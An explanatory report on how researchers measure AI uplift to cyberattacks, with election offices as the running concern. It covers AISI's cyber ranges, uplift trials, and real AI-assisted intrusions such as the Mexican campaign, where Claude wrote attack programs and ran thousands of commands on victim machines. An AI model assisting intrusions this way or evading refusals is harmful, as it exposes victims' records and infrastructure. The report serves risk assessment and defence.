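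Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had given the model only to selected industry partners because of its hacking ability. In a later AISI comparison, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 solved one of the difficult challenges in under 11 minutes for $1.73.

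High scores on separate challenges are weak evidence that a model can complete a whole attack, because an attack needs many steps in a row to work. If a model has a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps and gets only one try per step, its chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, it is about 72%. A real attacker can retry or look for another route, so the true figure also depends on how well the model recovers from failure, which a single challenge hardly tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) listed other shortcomings of these challenges, including a lack of realism and poor representation of defenders' monitoring. For these reasons, AISI began building cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out an attack.

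### The Last Ones, April 2026

AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network with weak defences. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as 32 steps in nine milestones, ending with the theft of sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI built a route through the network for models to find, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network.

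In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. An attacker trying to steal data who stops at step 22 usually leaves without the database, so the average is better for tracking progress than for judging danger. Models also got further with more computing power, up to the limit AISI set, so an attacker who could afford more might do better than these results suggest.

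AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access to the network. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

The model also failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least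 that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had solved it before.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Some people doubted that the model was as important as Anthropic suggested, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. One of the sceptics' arguments was that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of benchmarks. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique but a poor reason to doubt that it was dangerous, since both models might be.

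Models also improved faster than AISI expected. AISI measures progress partly by time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human expert work) that a model can complete at a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded its projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Time horizons would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

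### Zero Energy, December 2026

The Last Ones had become too easy to show differences between the best models, so AISI built a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. AISI did not deliberately include a route through it, so any route would be one that the designers had missed or failed to close.

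On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, the version before it, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, although AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

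The models received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of one part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Headlines mostly gave the time of the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that the five months are not a human baseline, because AISI spent them building a network rather than breaking into one.

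AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where a model could make a lot of progress by applying known techniques competently. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
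| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Small, but hardened and reviewed by experts |
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Automated defences | Lacking | Present |
| People or AI responding to the attack | None | None |
| Starting point | Access to the network | Access to the network, plus extra internal access by mistake |
| Full successes | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

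If a model succeeds in 12 runs out of 12 on one network, its true success rate on that network is above 78% with 95% confidence. How GPT-6.2 Astra would do on other hardened networks is much less certain, because all 12 runs were against Zero Energy, which makes the sample a single network. Any weakness that AISI's designers overlooked in it would have been there in every run.

### The conditions of the December test

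AISI tested the models without OpenAI's release safeguards and says in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI says it then launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk hacking help, and it reserves a more permissive version for security professionals it has approved.

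How much these safeguards reduce the danger depends on how often they fail. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these are rates per request, and an attacker can try more than once. OpenAI also restricts accounts it considers high-risk, so repeated attempts may get an attacker's account restricted. The published rates therefore don't measure how many determined attackers would eventually get useful help.

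Such safeguards do not restrict people who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and its later measurements showed a narrower gap. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, open-weight models would reach GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities during 2027. However, AISI warned that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the best models' recent jumps in ability.

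Just as important, Zero Energy ran automated protection but had nobody watching for an intruder or responding to one. The test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. Good defenders might have ended some of these runs in the first hour. But election offices have not always had good defenders. Illinois staff took 19 days to notice the intruders in 2016, and the UK Electoral Commission took 14 months. With detection that slow, a 15.4-hour attack would be over long before anyone reacted, though a conspicuous attack might be noticed sooner.

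A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. They had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The results are therefore good evidence about moving through a network and taking control of it, but poor evidence about getting in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

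Zero Energy also differed from most workplaces in other ways. It was small and had no cloud services or employees, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation. Without employees, an attacker could not use the route by which someone got into State 4's systems in 2016, when a county worker opened an infected attachment. Differences like these can make a network easier to attack in some ways and harder in others, since a real office gives an attacker more ways in but also more to get through.

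The software on the range also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. This is fairly realistic for an election office, because the UK commission was running an email server without fixes that had come out at least three months earlier.

Some conditions held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. AISI calls the outcome "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for the models' abilities on this range. However, the measured success rate is not a minimum for attacks on real organisations, where defenders and safeguards could lower it.

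### The developers' own tests

OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous their hacking abilities could be, and both GPT-6.2 models are in the top category, "Critical". A model belongs there if it can either find unknown weaknesses and develop working attacks on many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were one category lower.

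AISI says its results support the rating. Zero Energy fits the second condition closely but is much weaker evidence for the first, which concerns many real systems. Results from one simulated company can't show how a model would do across power grids, banks and voter databases.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tried GPT-6 Astra on more varied targets in collaboration with OpenAI. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, uses real systems grouped by how hard Irregular expected them to be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, released months earlier. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run but left 140 of these challenges unsolved, so its perfect record on one network does not mean that it can break into every system.

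### Why uplift needs a comparison group

All these tests compare models with one another. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare attackers:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model working alone succeeds at a task 70% of the time, and two kinds of attacker then use it.

| Attacker | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
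| Novice | 5% | 70% | 65 percentage points |
| Expert team | 80% | 90% | 10 percentage points |

A test of the model alone would give the same 70% no matter who was going to use the model. It could not show that the novice gains far more than the experts, or that the experts gain anything from a model that performs worse than they do.

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people of known skill, give them all the same task, and randomly assign who may use AI. Random assignment is important because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more experienced than those who don't, and would then have done better anyway. If the groups are large enough, random assignment evens out such differences, and the remaining gap in performance is due to the AI. A trial in which everyone works first without AI and then with it is easier to run, but people learn from the first round and get tired by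 the second.

The group without AI must have everything else a real attacker would have, such as a search engine and enough time. Otherwise the baseline is too low and the test overstates the uplift. The test understates the uplift if people in that group secretly use AI.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses a fuller version of this design, comparing novices without AI, novices with AI, AI models alone, and human experts. Testing the models alone shows whether novices improve or worsen the AI's results. If novices with AI do worse than the AI by itself, a developer who tests only novices will underestimate what the model makes possible. Including experts shows how much of the gap between novices and experts the AI closes. A similar study of hacking would answer most of the questions that the range results leave open.

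### Trials from 2024

*CyberSecEval 3* (Wan et al., 2024) describes an early trial of AI help with hacking, which Meta ran on 62 volunteers from its own staff. About half were specialists in attacking computer systems. The volunteers attempted one hacking exercise without AI and then another with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. The non-specialists got somewhat further with the model, but Meta found no statistically significant uplift for either group.

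This result was plausible for 2024. AISI says the best models of that time could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, so they could offer little help. The trial was also small, so a moderate gain might not have reached statistical significance. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have inflated the results with AI, but that makes the failure to find a clear gain somewhat more convincing.

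A phishing experiment from the same year found a much bigger effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 participants one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked on the link. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for personalised emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and improved.

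The participants in this experiment were the targets, so it compares emails rather than attackers with and without AI. The uplift it implies depends on what the attacker would have sent without AI. For someone who could write only generic messages, the rise in click rate from 12% to 54% is capability uplift. For a skilled team, the click rate hardly changes and the gain is in throughput, because the AI does research and writing that would take a person much longer.

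Experts and AI scored equally, but with about 25 people in each group, their true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to put down to chance. But for a click to lead to a break-in, the recipient still has to type in a password or open a harmful file, and the organisation's defences then have to miss it.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

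RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the best-designed trial of AI help for attackers, a randomised controlled trial commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on cybersecurity challenges. The trial focused on attackers below expert level because little was known about how much AI adds to the danger from them. The range results are also hardest to interpret for this group.

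The size of a trial limits what it can detect. If researchers split 157 people evenly into two groups, they have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 22 percentage points in the success rate, such as from 39% to 61%. They would miss a rise of 10 points about three times in four. A trial of this size is better suited to finding out whether AI greatly increases what novices can do than to measuring modest help.

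Any uplift that RAND measured also came from the models of late 2025. The trial ended about three months before Mythos Preview appeared and ten months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. If time horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months, they grew more than fourfold in those ten months. AISI can test a new model on a range within days, but trials with people, which give the strongest evidence on uplift, take months to recruit for, run and analyse. Unless progress slows down, their results will always be about models that attackers have already replaced.

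AI also helps defenders. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) tested this on 58 people, of whom 34 judged whether emails were phishing and 24 looked for signs of intruders on a network. With AI help, the email group wrongly flagged fewer harmless emails, and the network group missed fewer intrusions. The study is small, and its tasks are simpler than running a security team.

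Most trials of attackers give AI only to the attacker, against a target that doesn't respond. If election offices adopt AI tools too, the increase in successful attacks could be smaller than such a trial suggests. An experiment could measure this by giving AI to only the attackers, only the defenders, both or neither. The result might well depend on the office, since a county with no security staff would have nobody to use the tools.

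### From a company network to an election office

The range results support an inference about novices, even without a comparison group. In Zero Energy the models needed only a goal. Anyone who could give the same model the same goal, from the same starting position and without safeguards, should succeed about as often as the model did, however little they knew about hacking. Few novices could break into a hardened network by themselves, so for them nearly all of that success would be uplift. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the size of the uplift is still an inference. But it is a stronger one than was possible in 2024, when an attacker still had to do most of the work.

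A foreign intelligence service can already get into many networks, so AI is more likely to help it by making attempts cheaper and more numerous. At the median price, 100 runs like those in Zero Energy would cost about $17,000 and 1,000 runs about $168,000. Either sum is small for a government, and many criminal groups could afford the smaller one. As in the earlier worked example, ten times as many attempts can make at least one success far more likely even if no stage gets easier. These sums cover only model usage. Real attacks also need preparation and have consequences if someone traces them.

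It is harder to say which of the two ranges an election office resembles. Some offices are probably closer to The Last Ones. The UK Electoral Commission had unpatched software and weak passwords, and some American voter databases had no encryption or backups in 2016. Offices with such weaknesses could be vulnerable to models weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. Other offices have several layers of protection, government help, and some defences that neither range included, such as staff who investigate alerts.

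Both ranges also end when the model has control of a computer or has taken the data. Neither simulates an election, so they leave out provisional ballots, printed voter lists and hand recounts. A model that succeeds in every run on Zero Energy has shown it can take over a simulated company, but its chance of changing who votes or who wins could still be close to zero. No published trial has measured that chance.

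## Observed use of AI in real attacks

AISI's simulated networks had no employees and nobody responding to intruders. Real attackers have used AI against working organisations, and one public case involves an electoral authority. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that someone had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies, including the National Electoral Institute, which runs the country's federal elections and issues its voter cards. The institute says it found no breach.

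### The intrusions in Mexico

Gambit published a first account on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), by the security company SOCRadar, summarises the technical report. According to this summary, the attacker prepared in November 2025 and was active from late December to mid-February. The nine victims were the tax authority, the electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and health department, and the water utility in Monterrey.

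The attacker seems to have wanted identity records and had no particular interest in elections, it appears. Gambit's chief strategy officer said the attacker was trying to compromise every government identity possible and had asked Claude where else to find them. *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that Gambit did not think a foreign government was behind the campaign.

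Claude helped the attacker get in, wrote and corrected attack programs, and ran commands on the victims' machines. GPT-4.1 turned raw data about each server into a structured report that the attacker could use to decide where to go next. The attacker therefore used AI in the first four of the five attack stages, from reconnaissance to copying data. The attacker set the goals and gave Claude 1,088 instructions, and Claude responded with 5,317 commands, or about five per instruction. According to SOCRadar, Claude accounted for about 75% of the commands run remotely.

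That share does not measure uplift. If every command would have taken the attacker equally long, and Claude's took no time, handing over 75% of them would make the attacker at most four times as fast (1 ÷ 0.25). The real gain could be smaller, since reading Claude's results takes time. It could also be much larger if the attacker could not have written some of the commands, and the recovered records show the attacker asking for explanations of unfamiliar systems.

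The gain from GPT-4.1 is easier to see. It produced 2,597 reports on 305 of the tax authority's internal servers. If a person needed ten minutes for each report (an invented figure), the work would take about 433 hours, or nearly 11 forty-hour weeks, while the whole campaign lasted seven or eight weeks. An experienced intruder might have ignored most of those servers, so the time saved may be far less, but a lone attacker could hardly have studied all of them by hand. Movement inside the network was one of the stages where AI did the most work in Mexico, but the older election cases contain little about that stage.

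The methods were ordinary. The attacker used 20 exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities, and some victims were running systems that their makers no longer supported.

Accounts differ on the number of victims and attackers. An early summary, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), reports at least ten victims, including a financial institution, while later accounts report nine. Live Science describes a small group of attackers, and SOCRadar describes a single operator. Gambit counts 195 million taxpayer records, but Mexico has about 130 million people, so the records can't each represent a different living taxpayer.

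### What the electoral institute disputes

The institute told Bloomberg that it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. The tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The state government of Jalisco also denied a breach of its systems and said that only federal networks were affected. If Jalisco is right, at least one federal body lost data, which casts some doubt on the tax authority's denial.

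Gambit's researchers were looking for traces of active hackers online when they found exposed material that included long conversations with Claude. Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026) adds that Gambit recovered material from servers the attacker controlled. Such records are good evidence of what the attacker tried and which tools they used.

Anthropic and OpenAI partly confirmed the story. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned accounts but said its tools had refused to help, which is hard to reconcile with 2,597 finished reports. In their statements in The Star, neither company said whether the electoral institute lost any data.

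Gambit claims that the attacker copied about 13,800 voter card records from the institute itself and that tens of millions more were "estimated accessible". The first claim is much stronger because it is about files that the attacker either had or did not have, while the second is an estimate of what someone could have reached. Language models sometimes present guesses as findings, so an AI-written note that a database is open would not prove that it was.

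The institute could settle much of the dispute by comparing the 13,800 records with its own, but the public accounts mention no such comparison. Even a match would leave some doubt about the source, because Mexicans use the voter card as everyday identification and other organisations therefore hold its details.

The institute's denial also does not rule out an intrusion. The institute reported that it had not found an intruder, but the UK Electoral Commission could have said the same for the 14 months that intruders had access to its server. The attacker in Mexico wanted logs deleted, so clean logs would not be conclusive. The institute also gave its answer in February, before Gambit published the technical report.

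The institute had already been looking for intrusions. In December 2025 the journalist Ignacio Gómez Villaseñor alleged, in a separate case, that a group called Sc0rp10n had lasting access to its servers. Particle News' *INE denies new hack after claims Sc0rp10n is selling internal access* reports that the institute, the federal security ministry and an outside company examined material on the dark web and found none of the institute's data in it. Engineers were still checking parts of the network for hidden ways in. The institute said the voter registry was isolated and that nothing suggested a compromise. That review could have made staff more alert to the campaign that started later that month, but it could not rule out a theft in January.

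Both sides could be right about the part they know best, because the attacker may have taken voter card records from a secondary system while the registry stayed isolated. In the District of Columbia, the copied voter data was on a web host's server. The evidence that AI ran much of the campaign is much stronger than the evidence that the institute lost records. Other security companies have repeated the claim of lost records without adding evidence for it. Check Point lists "electoral infrastructure" among the things the attacker reached, but it cites Gambit.

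Even on Gambit's account, the attacker only copied voter records. That would put the case at the same level as Illinois in 2016, and there is no claim that anyone changed a registration.

### A water utility's control systems

In the same campaign, an AI-assisted attack on the Monterrey water utility stopped at a barrier. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, helped Gambit examine the intrusion and analysed more than 350 files, mostly attack programs written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attackers seriously compromised the utility's office network in January 2026, then tried and failed to reach the systems that control water and drainage.

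The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that connected it to the control systems. Claude identified the server as important, read the manufacturer's documentation and ran a large automated password-guessing attack. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had got into the control systems.

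An election office may have a similar boundary between its everyday computers and the equipment that counts votes. With AI help, an intruder who knows nothing about elections could learn within hours of getting in which machine matters. That would be capability uplift at the reconnaissance and movement stages. In Monterrey, though, staff could open the connecting server's login page from the office network, so an intruder on that network could at least try passwords. Officials are supposed to keep vote-counting equipment off such networks, which leaves no login page to attack. The Monterrey case is a closer match for a county that has broken that rule.

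SOCRadar credits routine defences with stopping the attacker at the utility, namely better patching and maintenance and tighter control of passwords, and says the attacker struggled to spread there. Dragos describes the office network less favourably, but both agree that the outcome was better than at several other victims. The attacker and the AI models were the same at all nine bodies, so differences in outcome are some evidence about their defences, though the attacker may also have tried harder at some than at others.

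Dragos found no new techniques in the intrusion. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for it that combined 49 modules, all based on publicly known methods. Claude also turned a basic tool for controlling compromised machines into a professional one within two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of such work to hours. It also says that it has investigated real attacks without finding AI that can disrupt infrastructure on its own, and that public discussion has sometimes exaggerated the danger. This judgement is more credible because Dragos sells protection and has little to gain from playing down the threat.

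### Spies, criminals and a hacktivist

Anthropic had disclosed an earlier campaign in November 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic said the attacks ran largely autonomously, with people choosing the targets. Independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that others could look for in their own logs. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the activity. Gambit's case was easier to believe, partly because the attacker left files behind.

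Amazon's security researchers reported a simpler use of AI, at the entry stage. According to Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall filters the traffic entering a network, so an attacker who controls one can sometimes get into the network, but the firewall count doesn't show how many networks this attacker entered. The count is some evidence of throughput uplift, though criminals were compromising devices in bulk before they had AI.

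Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest account of misuse from a developer. It covers December 2025 to August 2026, and its hacking cases include a Russian espionage group, Chinese-speaking operators (two of them undergraduates), and criminals apparently affiliated with the extortion group ShinyHunters. Anthropic concludes that labour and tools no longer separate state operations from individuals as they once did.

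| Attackers | Stages AI served | What people still did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico, 2025–26 | First four | Set goals and gave over 1,000 instructions |
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | First four | Chose the targets |
| Firewall attacks | Entry | Little public detail |
| Russian espionage group | First four | Chose targets and adjusted the AI's standing instructions |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | First four | Set broad goals and demanded money |
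| French-speaking hacktivist | First four | Chose the political targets and published the data |

The hacktivist case is the closest to elections among Anthropic's cases. In spring 2026, one person attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The attacker tracked 42 organisations as targets and got inside at least 14. The attacker took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign management platform. Many election offices also depend on outside software companies, and some are probably no better defended than a political party.

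The same attacker corrupted one victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the attacker back in. An election office that keeps its only backup on the network might not recover as easily as Ukraine did in 2014 with its offline copy. People could sabotage backups before AI existed, but this attacker did it while working alone on a campaign against dozens of organisations.

Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. This is loosely true, but the hacktivist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, using an attack program that Claude helped develop. The Chinese-speaking group's AI agents found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month. Installing updates promptly does not protect against such flaws until the maker learns of them.

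Greater AI autonomy did not always mean more damage, since a person directed every step in several of Anthropic's most serious cases. People generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing what they had stolen and making money from it. Anthropic's explanation is that AI lowers the cost of a campaign while leaving the possible reward about the same, so targets that were once not worth the effort become worth attacking. A small county election office is a plausible example because it holds personal data but little money.

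Stolen access to AI could also make attackers harder to identify. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on other people's AI accounts, so the activity appeared to come from the account holders. Anthropic adds that investigators can no longer infer from an attack's sophistication that a state is responsible. If fear of retaliation has helped keep governments from tampering with elections, both developments weaken that fear a little.

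### The 2026 elections

No known public report ties AI to an attack on American election infrastructure during the 2026 elections. EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) reports that on 16 October the two agencies warned election officials and campaigns to expect phishing messages that AI had made more convincing, but it mentions no actual attack. In June the security company Check Point had found no sign of widespread attacks on voting systems or vote counting, according to MeriTalk's *Hackers Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections, Report Says* (2026). Check Point did expect phishing and AI-assisted influence campaigns against the wider political world.

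DiMolfetta reported failed break-in attempts and traffic spikes on election day, but none has a known link to AI. An AI program did access Georgia state data that October, but the governor said the state's voting equipment was offline. Less is known about elections in other countries. Anthropic's September report names no electoral authority as a victim in its hacking cases, although the period it covers includes the Mexican campaign.

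This absence is weak evidence that attackers didn't use AI, because a victim usually can't tell whether they did. A server log records the command that arrived, but not who or what wrote it. The failed attempts on election day would probably have looked the same to the election office whether a model or a person wrote them. AI's role in Mexico became public only because the attacker left conversations where Gambit could find them. The record for 2026 can therefore support "no known case", but not a low estimate of how often attackers used AI.

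### The missing comparison

Anthropic defines uplift much as researchers do, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. But it has no record of the same attackers working without AI, so its statement that an operation would until recently have needed many skilled people is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. SOCRadar's claim that one operator in Mexico worked like a team has the same weakness.

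The hacktivist's success rate does not establish that AI made an amateur more capable than an intelligence service. The hacktivist got into 14 of 42 targets, or 33%, while the Russian operation of 2016 got into election systems in two of the 21 states that federal officials counted as targets, or about 10%. But in most of those states the Russians only scanned, and the political parties' websites that the hacktivist attacked may be easier to enter than state election systems. Nobody knows how many of the 42 the hacktivist would have entered without AI.

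A before-and-after comparison might be possible for some groups. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before its affiliates used Claude in this way, so researchers could compare how many organisations it breached each month, and how quickly, before and after. The result would be rough because membership, targets and defences would also have changed, but it would still be better than comparing a real attack with an imagined one.

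The published cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic says it selected the most notable activity it had found, so its cases aren't evidence of typical misuse. Gambit found its attacker because the attacker carelessly left the server holding the evidence exposed, and attackers who secure their servers are less likely to appear in such a report. Skilled users of AI may therefore be missing from the public record, just as patient intruders are missing from the record of election attacks.

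Each developer sees only what passes through its own models. In Mexico, the attacker divided the work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so neither company could have seen the whole operation from its own records. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes related later activity in which attackers also used several models to solve problems as they arose. Developers cannot see attacks that use open-weight models. They also may not learn whether a command they saw worked, and victims who see the damage may not learn that AI was involved.

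Commercial interests affect how companies present their findings. Gambit's chief executive said the Mexican case was "changing all the game rules we have ever known", and a young security company benefits if customers believe that. SOCRadar's article ends by recommending its own products, and Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concludes that prevention alone is not enough. AI developers have mixed incentives, since a report of misuse advertises both a model's power and the company's vigilance. These interests don't make the findings false, but they are a good reason to rely more on recovered files and counts than on how the companies characterize them.

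The record also lags behind the technology. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, the model that analysed the Mexican tax authority's servers, in April 2025, months before the attack began. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Claude Fable and Mythos models. It attributes this partly to their safeguards, but it can count only the misuse it detects. The attackers in these cases therefore used weaker models than the ones that took over AISI's hardened network in December 2026.

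## Do AI evaluations measure the stages that were hard?

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in all 12 runs, but that result matters less to election officials if the difficult parts of the test differ from those of an attack on an election. Two published methods, neither specific to elections, are meant to connect AI tests with past attacks. Google DeepMind's method is designed to find the steps that require the most resources from attackers. The other, from the research organisation SaferAI, estimates how AI changes the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they do.

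### The most expensive steps

Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it sharply lowers the cost of attacks. Some stages of an attack have taken experts months, so most people have been unable to carry out complex attacks. Their framework has four steps: choose a set of typical attacks, find the expensive stages, test AI models on those stages, and score how far AI lowers the cost. They compare the set of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) explain in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that the purpose is to help defenders choose protections before attackers exploit AI.

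They chose the typical attacks based on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's records of other breaches. Much of what they knew about AI misuse came from watching known hacking groups use Gemini, Google's model, so they could have missed groups that preferred other models. Several of the seven attack types they chose also appear in the election record, including the kind of database attack that worked in Illinois, phishing like that which exposed a password in State 4, ransomware like Hall County's, and floods of traffic. The list has no category for insiders who give others access, as officials did in Coffee County and Mesa County.

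To find the hard stages, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take a Google security specialist of median skill to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. The attacks included the 2015 sabotage of Ukraine's power grid and the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax, but none targeted an election. The researchers then applied the 10% test for bottlenecks described earlier.

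| Stage in the seven-stage chain | Cases in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

Weaponization, delivery and exploitation correspond to the entry stage, so entry took about 54% of the cost. If AI made entry free and changed nothing else, an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 2.2 times as many attacks (1 ÷ 0.46).

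This can be compatible with the election record, even though nine of the ten known attackers who had to break in succeeded, because a stage can be expensive without being likely to fail. The election attackers also mostly relied on ordinary weaknesses, which are cheaper to use than custom-made tools. The Google experts priced only notorious attacks that had got through, so we can't use their estimates to tell where attacks tend to fail.

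The averages are also fragile. Only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each case. Leaving out one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, cuts the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs. The model solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. It could issue at most 30 commands per challenge, and it often got the details of a command wrong or tried the same generic approach repeatedly. The researchers concluded in early 2025 that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. Newer models have since scored much higher.

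They also found that AI evaluations concentrated on exploiting weaknesses and neglected how attackers hide and keep their access, and this finding has held up better. Gemini had a 40% success rate on challenges that tested hiding, against about 6% on those that tested exploiting weaknesses. Hiding mattered in the UK Electoral Commission case, where intruders had access for 14 months, but Zero Energy still had nobody looking for the intruder.

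The last step, scoring the fall in cost, remained largely a proposal. The published results are success rates and a chart of where savings might occur. They don't measure how much cheaper AI makes any particular attack.

### Estimating risk with and without AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments. For each one, they estimate:

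expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

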